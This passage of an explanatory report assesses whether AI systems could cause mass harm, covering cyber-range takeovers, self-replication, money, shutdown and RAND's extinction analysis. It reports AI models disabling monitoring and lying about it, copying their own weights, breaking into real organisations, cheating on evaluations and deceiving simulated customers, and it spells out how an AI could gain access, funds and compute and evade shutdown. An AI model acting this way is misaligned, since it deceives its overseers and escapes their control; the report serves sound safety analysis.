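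Other results suggest that the models did help somewhat. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group completed the step. The AI group also successfully grew cells about six days sooner. However, the models often gave wrong details on one of the harder tasks, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Participants could ask for written advice at any time, but they still had to learn to do the work by hand.

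This trial is probably the sceptics' best evidence that good answers from an AI model do not turn a beginner into a competent technician. But it tested models from mid-2025, and models have improved a good deal since. By October 2026, nobody had reported repeating the trial with newer ones.

The trial's participants were also beginners, so their failures are a poor guide to how experienced technicians would do. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a superintelligent AI might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory, and those assistants could be experienced. The participants decided for themselves what to ask and when, and smart glasses that corrected mistakes as they happened might get better results. Hong and colleagues did not test this, although 60% of the AI group uploaded images for the models to analyse.

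Knowingly making something dangerous with AI advice is misuse. Cases where an AI instructs people support the argument about harm that no human intended only if those people don't understand the purpose of their work. The people with the most useful skills are often the hardest to deceive. It is easier to hide the purpose from someone carrying a box than from an experienced biologist, who may well recognise what she is making.

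### Operating machines

An AI system that controls a machine doesn't need a person to agree to do the work. Yudkowsky and Soares say that software seems to limit today's robots more than hardware does. They note that developers have recently made impressive progress by training robot-controlling models in simulation, where practice runs faster than in the real world. They also think that companies might choose to put AI systems in charge of whole fleets of robots, and that the longer AI takes to become very capable, the more robots there will be for it to take over. They give no figures for these claims.

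To do harm through a robot, an AI system needs one that accepts commands over a network and has a body suited to the task. It also needs a way to get its own commands accepted, and enough time to act before somebody cuts the power. An arm that welds car doors, for example, may be bolted to the floor and repeat the same few movements all day. Even an exact count of the world's robots therefore wouldn't settle whether an AI system could do serious harm this way. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 100,000 robots, that one in ten accepts commands from outside the building, and that one in ten of those can move to where it would be needed. That leaves 1,000, without accounting for any that require a password.

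"Remotely operable" can also mean several things. An engineer at home might be able to read a robot's temperature, send it a new program or steer it directly. Reading the temperature gives no control over what the robot does, but sending a new program may give a lot. A figure for "connected" robots that combined all three would overstate the danger.

People often overlook that the number of capable robots can change. There may be too few to matter in 2026, but Karnofsky's scenario of 300 million AI copies is set around 2036. If software is the main limit, the number could rise sharply even if nobody builds new robots, because one update can improve every machine of the same model. More robots would not necessarily mean more that an AI system could control, since manufacturers could sell ten times as many and also make them much harder to take over.

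How many robots an AI system would need depends on the size of the harm. To survive without people, it would need everything that Naam's imaginary chip designer lacks, and a way to maintain it. Causing many deaths might take far fewer machines, working for only a few hours. A shortage of robots is therefore a better reason to doubt that an AI system could replace humanity than to doubt that one could cause a national disaster.

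An AI system could also use people to get machines. In February, an account on RentAHuman offered $90 for the design of a robot's outer shell, including measurements and holes for cameras, and explained, "I need a body." Thirty-one people applied. Mehta and Deshkumar consider the listing consistent with an agent having written it, though a person could have written the same text as a joke.

Many of the machines that could do the most damage, such as pumps, valves and electrical switches, aren't robots in the usual sense. They are already installed and connected to things that people depend on, and computers often control them. The shortage of robot bodies is irrelevant for these machines, because an AI system's ability to use them depends on whether it could get access to those computers.

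## Getting access, money and computers

An AI system needs access to the computer that controls a valve to open the valve remotely. It needs money to hire a courier, and it needs another computer to run on if it is to keep going after its owner shuts it out. Researchers have tested AI systems' ability to break into computers far more thoroughly than their ability to earn money or move to new computers.

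### Breaking into a simulated company

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, builds simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges, for AI agents to attack. One, called The Last Ones, has about 20 computers. Taking it over involves 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete takeover by a model. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

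In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for the earlier version. With so few attempts, two equally good versions could easily get those scores by chance. But the newer version was also the first model to solve Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems, finishing 3 of 10 attempts. The April version had got stuck on that range's ordinary office computers, before it was really tested on the industrial part. Epoch AI's *are mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that some people who thought Mythos Preview was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were talking about the earlier version.

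Attacking either range is easier than carrying out a real attack. AISI gives the agent access to the network at the start. The ranges have no defenders, little of the software that companies use to block intruders, and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in. A sceptic could accept all the results above and still doubt that a model could break into a well-run power company.

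AISI then built harder ranges, and in December 2026 it published results from the hardest so far, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing commercially sensitive research. AISI spent five months on it with help from the American security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Nobody planted a route to the target. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, not counting a GPT-6 Astra run lost to an unrelated technical fault.

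The attacks were also cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's median run at 15.4 hours and $168, and GPT-6 Astra's at 42.6 hours and $429. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, probably for one of its faster runs.

Zero Energy addresses part of the complaint about the earlier ranges, because it had stronger security and software that automatically guards each computer. But it had no security staff or other AI system to respond to alerts. The network was small, with no real users, no cloud services and none of the forgotten old machines that most companies have. AISI had also turned off a standard Windows protection because it didn't work well in the simulation.

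A mistake in the setup also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the machines on the outside, though they had no login credentials. AISI had meant to test whether they could get through that outer layer, and says future versions will test agents starting outside the network separately from agents starting inside it. The result is therefore good evidence that these models can take over a fairly secure network from the inside, weaker evidence that they could get inside unaided, and almost no evidence about whether they could avoid a security team looking for them.

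Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* similarly quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, as saying that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Help Net Security reports that he thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. An agent that could choose its target could avoid the best-defended companies, but access to many badly protected shops would be of little use if it needed to break into a particular power station.

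The models' safeguards were off during the Zero Energy runs, so the results measure ability rather than behavior in ordinary use. But success on a range can be an unreliable measure of ability. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the goal through a flaw in the test hasn't shown the skill the test was meant to measure, although being good at finding such flaws would also help a real attacker.

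Test results on this subject go out of date quickly. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks in the set, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours. AISI says it is unclear whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, and that longer tasks might expose new weaknesses.

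### Earning money, or stealing it

An AI system could earn money honestly, by running a business or doing freelance work. In the best-known experiment, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people from Andon Labs, which later set up the Luna shop, filled the shelves. The shop's value fell from about $1,000 to under $800. The model gave discounts to people who asked, sold metal cubes at a loss, and for a while told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost about $15, it didn't accept.

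Later in 2025 Anthropic ran a second phase with newer models, better tools and stricter procedures, and most of the loss-making weeks disappeared. But the shopkeeper was still easy to persuade. When The Wall Street Journal tried a version in its newsroom, journalists talked it into giving away most of its stock, and the business lost more than $1,000. This weakness would be serious for a system that had to support itself, because its customers would have every reason to exploit it.

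Freelance work is a better test of whether an agent could earn enough to cover its costs, because it needs no stock. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents the instructions and files from 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as animation, architecture and data analysis. Human evaluators then judged whether a reasonable client would accept the results. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. Many of the failures were basic, such as damaged files and unfinished work.

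An agent that rarely succeeds could still earn a living if its attempts are cheap enough. If each project pays $200, an agent that succeeds 2.5% of the time earns an average of $5 per attempt. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a single long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, and $46 and $1.19 with the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. If a freelance project used as much computing, the first two would lose money on average. DeepSeek V4-Pro would make an average profit of nearly $4 per attempt if it succeeded as often as the best agent did, which is doubtful. At that rate, any of them would also leave 39 dissatisfied clients for each satisfied one, and freelance websites tend to remove sellers like that.

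These results are from 2025, and newer agents would very probably do better. If the success rate rose to 25%, the same agent would earn $50 per attempt, and even GLM-5.2 would make a small profit. Small improvements in reliability can therefore make an unprofitable agent profitable. The system would still need a client, a verified account and somewhere to receive the money, all of which people arranged in these experiments.

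Simulations suggest that an agent's success in business may depend partly on how honest it is. In early 2026 Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench 2, in which a model runs a vending business for a simulated year. The model starts with $500 and is told to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance. Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average, a record at the time. Its tactics included telling a customer that a refund was on its way and then deciding not to send it. The customers weren't real and the instructions encouraged ruthlessness, so this is poor evidence of how the model would treat real people. But it does show that a model that can earn money may not be able to do so honestly.

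Theft would let a system get money without the slow work of finding customers. The cyber-range results make theft more plausible, because an agent that can take over a company's network might reach its payment systems. But the Zero Energy models only had to gain control of the research systems, and AISI ran the test without internet access. Neither these models nor the shopkeepers had to steal money, move it before a bank froze it, and spend it without being traced. A cyber-range score doesn't measure how well a model would do at any of those tasks.

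How easily an AI could fund a plan depends heavily on what the plan costs. A few hundred dollars would cover a courier, or one attack like those on Zero Energy, and an AI could raise that much through honest work or fraud with only modest success. Renting enough hardware to run anything like Karnofsky's 300 million copies would cost so much that an AI's ability to steal small sums is almost no reason to think it could pay for it.

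### Finding somewhere to run

A trained AI model consists of a very large file of numbers, called its *weights*, and the software that uses them. A leading model needs several specialised chips to run at a useful speed, so it can't just run unnoticed on somebody's laptop. To continue outside its owner's control, a system would have to obtain a copy of its weights, find suitable hardware, pay for it or break into it, install the copy and keep it running. Researchers call this *self-replication*. In 2025 AISI introduced RepliBench, a set of tests for the abilities that self-replication requires.

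According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, success on component tests of self-replication rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. These tests cover separate parts of the job, such as passing a financial company's identity checks to open an account. AISI still judged at the time that models were unlikely to replicate themselves in the real world, where they would have to do several of these things in a row without anyone noticing. That judgement is about a year old and predates all three models in the Zero Energy test. Their success is a reason to test self-replication again, but not to reverse AISI's judgement, because they didn't have to copy themselves.

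The hardest part of copying a model is getting its weights, and the difficulty depends on the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models secret and try to prevent theft, so anyone making a copy would first have to steal them. The weights of open-weight models, such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, can be downloaded by anyone, including an AI agent with an internet connection. AISI found that these two models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, and warned that people can remove the safeguards and run copies on private systems that can't be monitored. Haigh expects open models to roughly match the cyber abilities of the Astra models during 2027.

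This weakens the sceptic's third premise for open-weight models, because the developer can't withdraw a file that thousands of people already have. But the models still depend on people. Somebody owns each computer that runs a copy and pays for its electricity, and so far a person has nearly always installed the copy.

A system could also copy only the program that connects its model to its tools, without copying the model itself. This program is fairly small and can run on a cheap rented computer, sending requests to the model over the internet as an ordinary customer does. That would be much easier than stealing the model's weights, but the system would still depend on the company that runs the model, which could close the account.

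### Chains of steps and second tries

An AI system that passes every component test may still fail at the whole job, because it must succeed at every step in the same attempt. If each of *n* independent steps succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that they all succeed is *pⁿ*. For ten steps at 90% each, that is about 35%. At 60% each, close to the 2025 figure for self-replication tests, it is 0.6%.

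By the same arithmetic, a gain of about two percentage points in the success rate at each step can double the number of takeovers. A model that succeeds at about 96.3% of steps would finish all 32 steps of The Last Ones in 3 attempts out of 10, while one that succeeds at about 98.4% would finish in 6 out of 10.

Real steps aren't equally hard. If Mythos Preview had had the same 96.3% chance at every step, it would have completed about 18 steps on average before its first failure, but its actual average in April was 22. Its failures probably clustered at a few difficult points late in the attack. In such cases the hardest step matters more than the average one, because a system that can't do one required step will never finish, however good it is at the others.

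Retries change the picture in the other direction. If a system can try a step *k* times, its chance of getting through that step is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*. With two tries at 90%, it rises to 99%, and ten such steps succeed together about 90% of the time instead of 35%. Here are the results for a ten-step plan:

| Tries allowed at each step | Each try succeeds 60% of the time | Each try succeeds 90% of the time |
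|---|---|---|
| One | 0.6% | 35% |
| Two | 17% | 90% |
| Three | 52% | 99% |
| Five | 90% | Over 99.9% |
| Unlimited, but each failure has a 20% chance of ending the plan | 29% | 80% |

A system can also start the whole plan again. If each attempt has a 35% chance of success, three attempts give it about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once, and ten give it about 99%. In a simulation that costs $168 and has no alarms, a system that finishes 3 runs in 10 is therefore almost as good as one that finishes them all.

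But the upper rows of the table hold only if failures are harmless and each try is independent of the others, and sometimes neither is true. A model that lacks the skill for a task may fail the same way every time, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on Zero Energy, and then a hundred tries are no better than one. The system also has to detect that it failed. The shopkeeper in *Project Vend* told people to send payments to an account it had made up, and an agent that doesn't detect that its payments are going astray won't look for another way to get paid.

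The last row covers the case where a failure can end the plan. A failed login might alert somebody, and a refused payment might freeze the card. If each failure has a one-in-five chance of ending the plan, the 60% system has only a 29% chance of success, even with unlimited retries. The ranges had no such penalty, so their results don't show what the figure would be in a real company. Sceptics who rely on the 35% figure assume that the system gets no second tries, while people who expect persistence to solve everything assume that nobody is watching. Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on the step. A program can usually rewrite faulty code in private as many times as needed, but it may get only one chance to deceive a particular bank clerk.

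### What the agent was given

All these tests concern resources that a system has to obtain, but many of the agents that companies use already have some of them. Luna began with $100,000 and a shop, and GPT-4 had a debit card before it hired anybody. An agent that manages a company's computers needs passwords that give it broad access, so it would hardly need to break into the network.

A model is also more likely to complete a plan if its owner has already given it the resources it needs. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of success, and the first four are to obtain an account, a password, some money and a computer. The model has a 35% chance of completing all ten. If the owner has supplied those four things, only six steps remain and the chance rises to 53%, although the model is no more capable. Comparing two models by their test scores can therefore be misleading if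 one is isolated and the other has broad access to an office's systems.

The claim that AI systems have no direct access to money or machines is true of only some deployments, so somebody has to check each one. For example, a hospital might use two agents. One drafts letters, which a secretary reads and sends. The other orders supplies, with its own email account, a monthly budget and a login to the stock system. Both may run on the same model, but for the second agent the sceptic's second premise is already partly false. The third may still hold if the hospital can cancel the agent's accounts quickly.

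To check a deployment, an evaluator would list the agent's accounts and passwords, including any it could find in the files it can read. They would also find out how much it can spend, which other computers it can reach, and whether it can create accounts or start programs. They would then check what enforces each limit, because the owner's description of the setup may be wrong. The Zero Energy models, for example, could reach internal systems from the start, which AISI hadn't intended. AISI has also disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber tests acted against real organisations.

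An agent in a sealed-off computing environment, or *sandbox*, may be able to learn more than its owner expects. In another AISI experiment, researchers put an agent built on OpenClaw in a sandbox and took some precautions to hide where it was. The agent still worked out which organisation was running it, inferred the identity of one of the people operating it and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research. This information gave the agent no new access, but a real employee's name is useful for impersonating a colleague.

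## What stands between a foothold and serious harm

Suppose an AI agent has taken over the office network of an electricity distribution company. It has several engineers' passwords, a few thousand dollars from the accounts department, and a courier who will deliver parcels without asking what is in them. It has a foothold but hasn't hurt anyone. What else it needs depends on whether the harm is a costly breach, mass deaths, or permanent harm, meaning human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control.

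### Four requirements

*Scale* is the number of people, sites or institutions the system must affect. *Time before detection* is how long the system can work before anyone who could stop it finds out. *Physical production* means making things that don't exist yet, such as a virus or a fleet of robots, rather than misusing equipment already in place. *Survival without human maintenance* means continuing to run when nobody supplies electricity or replaces broken parts.

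| Outcome | Scale | Time before detection | Physical production | Survival without human maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly breach | One organisation | Hours or days | No | No |
| Mass deaths | Many sites at once, or one hazard that spreads | Until it is too late to prevent most of the harm | Only if existing equipment can't do the harm | No |
| Permanent loss of human control | Every institution that could take control back | Until nobody can take control back | Possibly not | Not if people go on maintaining the system |
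| Extinction | Everyone, including people in remote places | Perhaps years, unless people have already lost control | Very probably | Yes, unless people help to the end or the harm continues by itself |

The agent in the example already has most of what a costly breach requires. The models that solved Zero Energy typically took less than two days. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* also lists real intrusions that companies disclosed in July 2026. Anthropic said three of its models had broken into three organisations during testing, and OpenAI said its system had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company.

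Mass deaths are harder to cause, partly because people repair things. An hour-long blackout kills few people, so the agent would have to disable equipment faster than crews could restore it. Once crews are restoring as many sites each day as the agent disables, the number out of action equals the number disabled each day multiplied by the days each repair takes. Suppose the agent can switch off five substations a day. If crews restore each one in two days, about ten are out at any time, which a large country could probably manage. If the agent can do damage that takes 60 days to repair, the number climbs towards 300. An evaluator would therefore want to know whether the stolen passwords allow lasting damage or only switching, and whether they would still work on the second day, when the company's engineers would be looking for the intruder.

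A virus that spreads from person to person doesn't require hundreds of separate attacks, but somebody has to do the physical work of making it. Most of the beginners in the 2025 laboratory trial couldn't do such work, even with advice from AI models.

Permanent loss of control doesn't require anyone to die. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) separates cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible, and notes that even the impossible cases need not end in extinction. The AI system doesn't have to take charge either. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control through disruption alone, for example if an agent damaged communications so badly that no government could function. Anyone claiming that the loss was permanent would also have to explain why people couldn't rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki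 state the general rule that evidence for one step toward a permanent catastrophe doesn't count as evidence for the whole route.

### RAND's search for a route to extinction

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains its reasoning in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. The researchers then tried to disprove this. They asked whether an AI system could kill every human, leaving aside whether it would try, and counted nothing less as extinction.

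Even an AI system that could launch all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. There aren't enough warheads to irradiate all usable farmland, and the fires would send less ash into the atmosphere than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

The team took pandemics more seriously. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of pathogens could probably come close to 100% lethality, but the system would still have to reach communities that had cut themselves off. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the study at length, reports that the researchers could neither show that such a pandemic was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out. They added that a less lethal disease might be enough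 if someone also fired nuclear weapons at the surviving population centres.

The third scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people produce each year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The researchers called this a true extinction threat, but found it unclear what part AI would play.

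From these scenarios they drew up four things an AI system would need:

1. The objective of causing extinction.
2. Control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants or the means to launch missiles.
3. The ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to hide what it is doing for long enough.
4. The ability to keep going without people to maintain it.

Vermeer's team concluded that a system lacking any one of the four would fail, and that extinction is implausible unless someone or something deliberately tries to cause it. Vermeer also thinks someone could plausibly create a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

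Sceptics can fairly cite the study against the idea that a clever enough program would inevitably cause human extinction. But it gives little reassurance about mass deaths short of extinction. By its standard, a nuclear war that killed most of humanity and a plague with 800,000 survivors both count as failures for the AI system. The fourth requirement also doesn't apply to smaller disasters, since a system can cause a great many deaths and then stop working.

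The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that campaigns on these dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argues that a system which had already taken control of humanity could order one part of the population to kill the rest, or have a small group build weapons for an invented reason. Such a system would not need to act quickly, because people who had lost control would probably never regain it. This weakens RAND's point about isolated communities, which are a serious obstacle only to a system that has to act quickly. But the reply assumes a system that already governs everyone, which is far more power than an agent with a few passwords has.

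### Capability and power

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the assumption that a very capable system would get that far. They distinguish capability, what a system is able to do, from power, its ability to change the world around it. An agent might know how to black out a city but be unable to do it because the control room uses separate equipment and two engineers have to approve each command.

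Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly through the places where it could do the most damage. They divide the process into three stages. In an example from Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, a company trains a new language model (invention), someone builds a legal research tool on it (innovation), and law firms adopt the tool in large numbers (diffusion). Narayanan and Kapoor think diffusion lags decades behind the technology in safety-critical fields because of regulation and the habits of large institutions. AI as Normal Technology gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

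In the newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor use slow adoption mainly to predict economic effects, although people often quote it as their whole case for safety. They say a reader could accept that part of their argument and reject the rest. Their case for safety is mainly that people can control AI without aligning it, which they say "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They also recommend *resilience*, which means preparing institutions to absorb and recover from harms that nobody predicted.

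Narayanan and Kapoor's premise that the risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it, looks weaker after the summer of 2026. They write that this gives society time to act, but one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was still in internal testing, according to The Korea Times. They could reply that connecting an agent to the internet is a form of deployment, whatever the company calls it, and that the result was a breach, not a disaster. The first reply is reasonable, but it means that slow adoption of AI protects hospitals and power companies less than it seems to, because a laboratory can expose them to an agent they never chose to use.

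Other critics agree that power is what matters, and say that people are handing it to AI systems. The Conversation's *Giving AI direct control over anything is a bad idea* (2023) says that AI could in theory kill large numbers of people, but that this depends largely on humans deciding to give it executive control. Sceptics can find that reassuring, while their opponents can read it as a prediction that humans will do so. At the electricity company, an agent might first draft the maintenance schedule for an engineer to correct. A year later the engineer approves the drafts without reading them. The company then stops staffing the night shift, and the agent ends up controlling part of the grid without having stolen a password.

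Slow adoption doesn't prevent this, and may make it harder to notice. *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that the effects of AI may arrive gradually, but only "at first". Sienicki and Sienicki think that a gradual transfer of authority could permanently disempower people, but only if they also lost any realistic way of taking it back. If the electricity company keeps engineers who can run the grid by hand, and makes them practise, it can still take back the work it has delegated.

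Critics also say that defenders have to cover every weakness while an attacker needs to find only one. Suppose a country has 200 electricity sites, and each has an independent 1% chance of a flaw that the agent can exploit. The chance that at least one site has such a flaw is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, which is a good reason to expect footholds. But if the agent has to take down 20 sites to black out the country, its chances are negligible, because on average it will find only two with a flaw. If all 200 sites run the same software, however, the same flaw would be present everywhere or nowhere, and the agent would have a 1% chance of being able to take down all of them. The critics' argument therefore applies to serious harm mainly where many sites share a weakness, and widespread use of one company's AI model could create such a weakness.

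*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that infrastructure able to withstand a hostile superintelligence would also withstand one controlled by a criminal or a hostile state. Neither perfect alignment nor confining a system to its developer's laboratory would provide that protection.

### Switching it off

The simplest defence is to turn the system off. This works for most AI systems in 2026 because one company runs the model on computers that it owns or rents and can shut down. In general, though, this defence depends on people knowing where the system is running, noticing the danger in time, and being willing to lose whatever else the system does for them. Some harm can also continue after a shutdown. For example, a dangerous parcel already in the post would still arrive, and a hospital's deleted records would still be missing.

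Finding every copy of a model is easy if the weights have never left the developer's servers, but it may be impossible if the model is open-weight. A leading model may also run in several data centres at once, so there may be no single place to shut it down, even when one company controls every copy.

Noticing in time depends partly on working out who is responsible. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident covers an attack that ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI didn't find out until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made the attack public, that its own agents had probably carried it out. A week's delay may not matter much after a break-in, but it would matter a great deal if the agents had been damaging equipment.

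Governments might be slower still. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants wanted completely different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system, so they first needed to know who was behind the attack. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as far as the scenario supposed. The exercise assumed that spread, so it is evidence of how prepared participants felt, not of how likely such an attack is.

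The assumption people most often forget is that someone will be willing to switch the system off. A hospital can cancel an agent that orders its supplies and go back to ordering by telephone. But if thousands of hospitals, banks and warehouses use the same model, switching it off may cause a disaster, and whoever decides can't be sure that they are preventing a larger one. Many users complained when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, even though that didn't threaten anyone's safety or livelihood on that scale.

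Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, shows how high the price could become if a dangerous system had already spread around the world. He considered three last resorts:

- Exploding nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Exposing the mainland United States to a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Other nuclear powers might mistake them for an attack, and ordinary buildings would shield many of the computers inside.
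- Shutting down the internet. Its many alternative routes make a complete shutdown unlikely to succeed, and the attempt would disrupt services that people need to survive.
- Releasing a specialised AI program to hunt the rogue one. Nobody knows whether this would work, and people could lose control of the hunter as well.

Vermeer concluded that none of these is likely to be reliable, and that the priority should be to prevent the situation. He deliberately left out more local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, which is what most people mean by pulling the plug. His paper is therefore a good answer to the view that a worldwide system would be easy to stop, but not to the view that people would stop it long before it spread that far.

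### What AI systems need from people

AI systems depend on people for electricity, replacement chips and repairs. The sceptical blog Economics from the Top Down treats this dependence as a nearly decisive obstacle, because a machine that killed its maintainers would soon stop working. The argument is both that a system would not want to destroy the people it needs and that it would be physically unable to finish destroying them if it tried.

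An AI system's dependence on people gives it a reason not to harm them only if it plans for its own survival and understands what that survival depends on. An agent whose only goal is to complete a task by Friday loses nothing if its data centre fails in November, and an agent that causes a disaster by mistake isn't weighing its survival. Dependence does restrain the far-sighted, self-preserving systems that people who fear extinction usually describe. But a system that could plan that well might also find replacements for the people it needs before turning on anyone, or keep some people working for it.

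The claim about physics holds whatever the system's goal is. The Sociable reports that, in the pandemic scenario, RAND's researchers thought the infrastructure AI depends on would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died. Even a system without a goal of surviving would need to keep running long enough to hunt down the last isolated communities. The heat-trapping gases may be an exception, because they would keep warming the planet after the last data centre had failed. Vermeer lists survival without people as a general requirement, but The Sociable doesn't include it among the minimum requirements for the gas scenario.

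Neither claim gives much reassurance about mass deaths. If an agent causes a winter blackout that also cuts off its own electricity, people will still freeze to death. If a system doesn't plan for its own survival, its dependence on human maintenance makes extinction much harder to cause but does little to prevent a national disaster.

This dependence could also weaken over time. RAND warns in another report that combining human-level AI with highly mobile robots could add to national security risks, although it expects the benefits of advanced robots to outweigh them. But to replace human maintenance completely, robots would have to run mines, chip factories and power stations, and repair one another. Humans could permanently lose control without any of that if people kept doing this work, whether because they were paid, threatened or never told what had changed.

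### What official assessments conclude

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is the nearest thing to an official international view. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it, more than 100 experts contributed, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). The report defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, a system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and a setting that gives it the opportunity.

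According to the report, current systems show early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. In laboratory tests, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated monitoring and then made false statements about it. In another test, researchers gave a model access to what they presented as its own code and weights, and it copied them to a new server. Outside such tests, systems showed these abilities inconsistently, and they usually failed in basic ways or people caught them. Loss of control would require a system to combine several of these abilities over a long period. The report says experts disagree widely about how likely this is, because they disagree about what future systems will be able to do, how they will behave, and where people will deploy them.

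Its analysis of the last of these supports those who think people will hand over power voluntarily. It warns that competition may push companies to give AI systems more access and permissions than is safe, because restrictions take time and money. It also distinguishes active loss of control, in which systems undermine oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they gradually lose control. Its conclusion about current systems covers only the active kind.

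Some of the evidence behind that verdict is already out of date. The report says that agents reliably fail at longer tasks and cannot yet plan and book travel, and its examples of their ability to replicate come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which were already old when it was published. GPT-6.2 Astra's success on Zero Energy shows that agents can now finish some long tasks, but it doesn't show that one could hide for months while people looked for it. The verdict probably still holds, though by a smaller margin than in February.

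It was still the standard reference that autumn. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), published in September, cites it and says that AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was more worried. He warned, according to The Korea Times, that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. He knows more than most about what unreleased models can do, but his warning was a forecast, not the finding of an official assessment.

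*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a July 2026 document on the website of Singapore's AI Safety Institute, has a different purpose from the February report. It recommends that researchers track early warning signs, such as systems that can copy themselves, resist shutdown or improve the software that connects them to their tools. It also says that models with the most advanced hacking abilities, such as Claude Mythos, need continuous monitoring, and it warns that people could lose control by deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems. A system released this way would not need to escape or steal anything, and supporters might pay for its computers and keep them running.

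## Judging whether a system acted on its own

In 2026 several AI companies and the UK's AISI disclosed that agents they were testing had attacked computers belonging to other people. Many news reports said that the agents had acted on their own or "gone rogue". Critics replied that people had built the agents, given them their tasks and failed to contain them. Both can be right about the same incident, because a system can have a lot of independence in one respect and almost none in another. Six questions help to separate these respects:

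1. Who set the goal?
2. Who chose the steps?
3. Who supplied the access?
4. Had anyone stated a limit that ruled out what the system did?
5. Did the system go on after something blocked it?
6. Could a human have stopped it?

### Why each answer is a matter of degree

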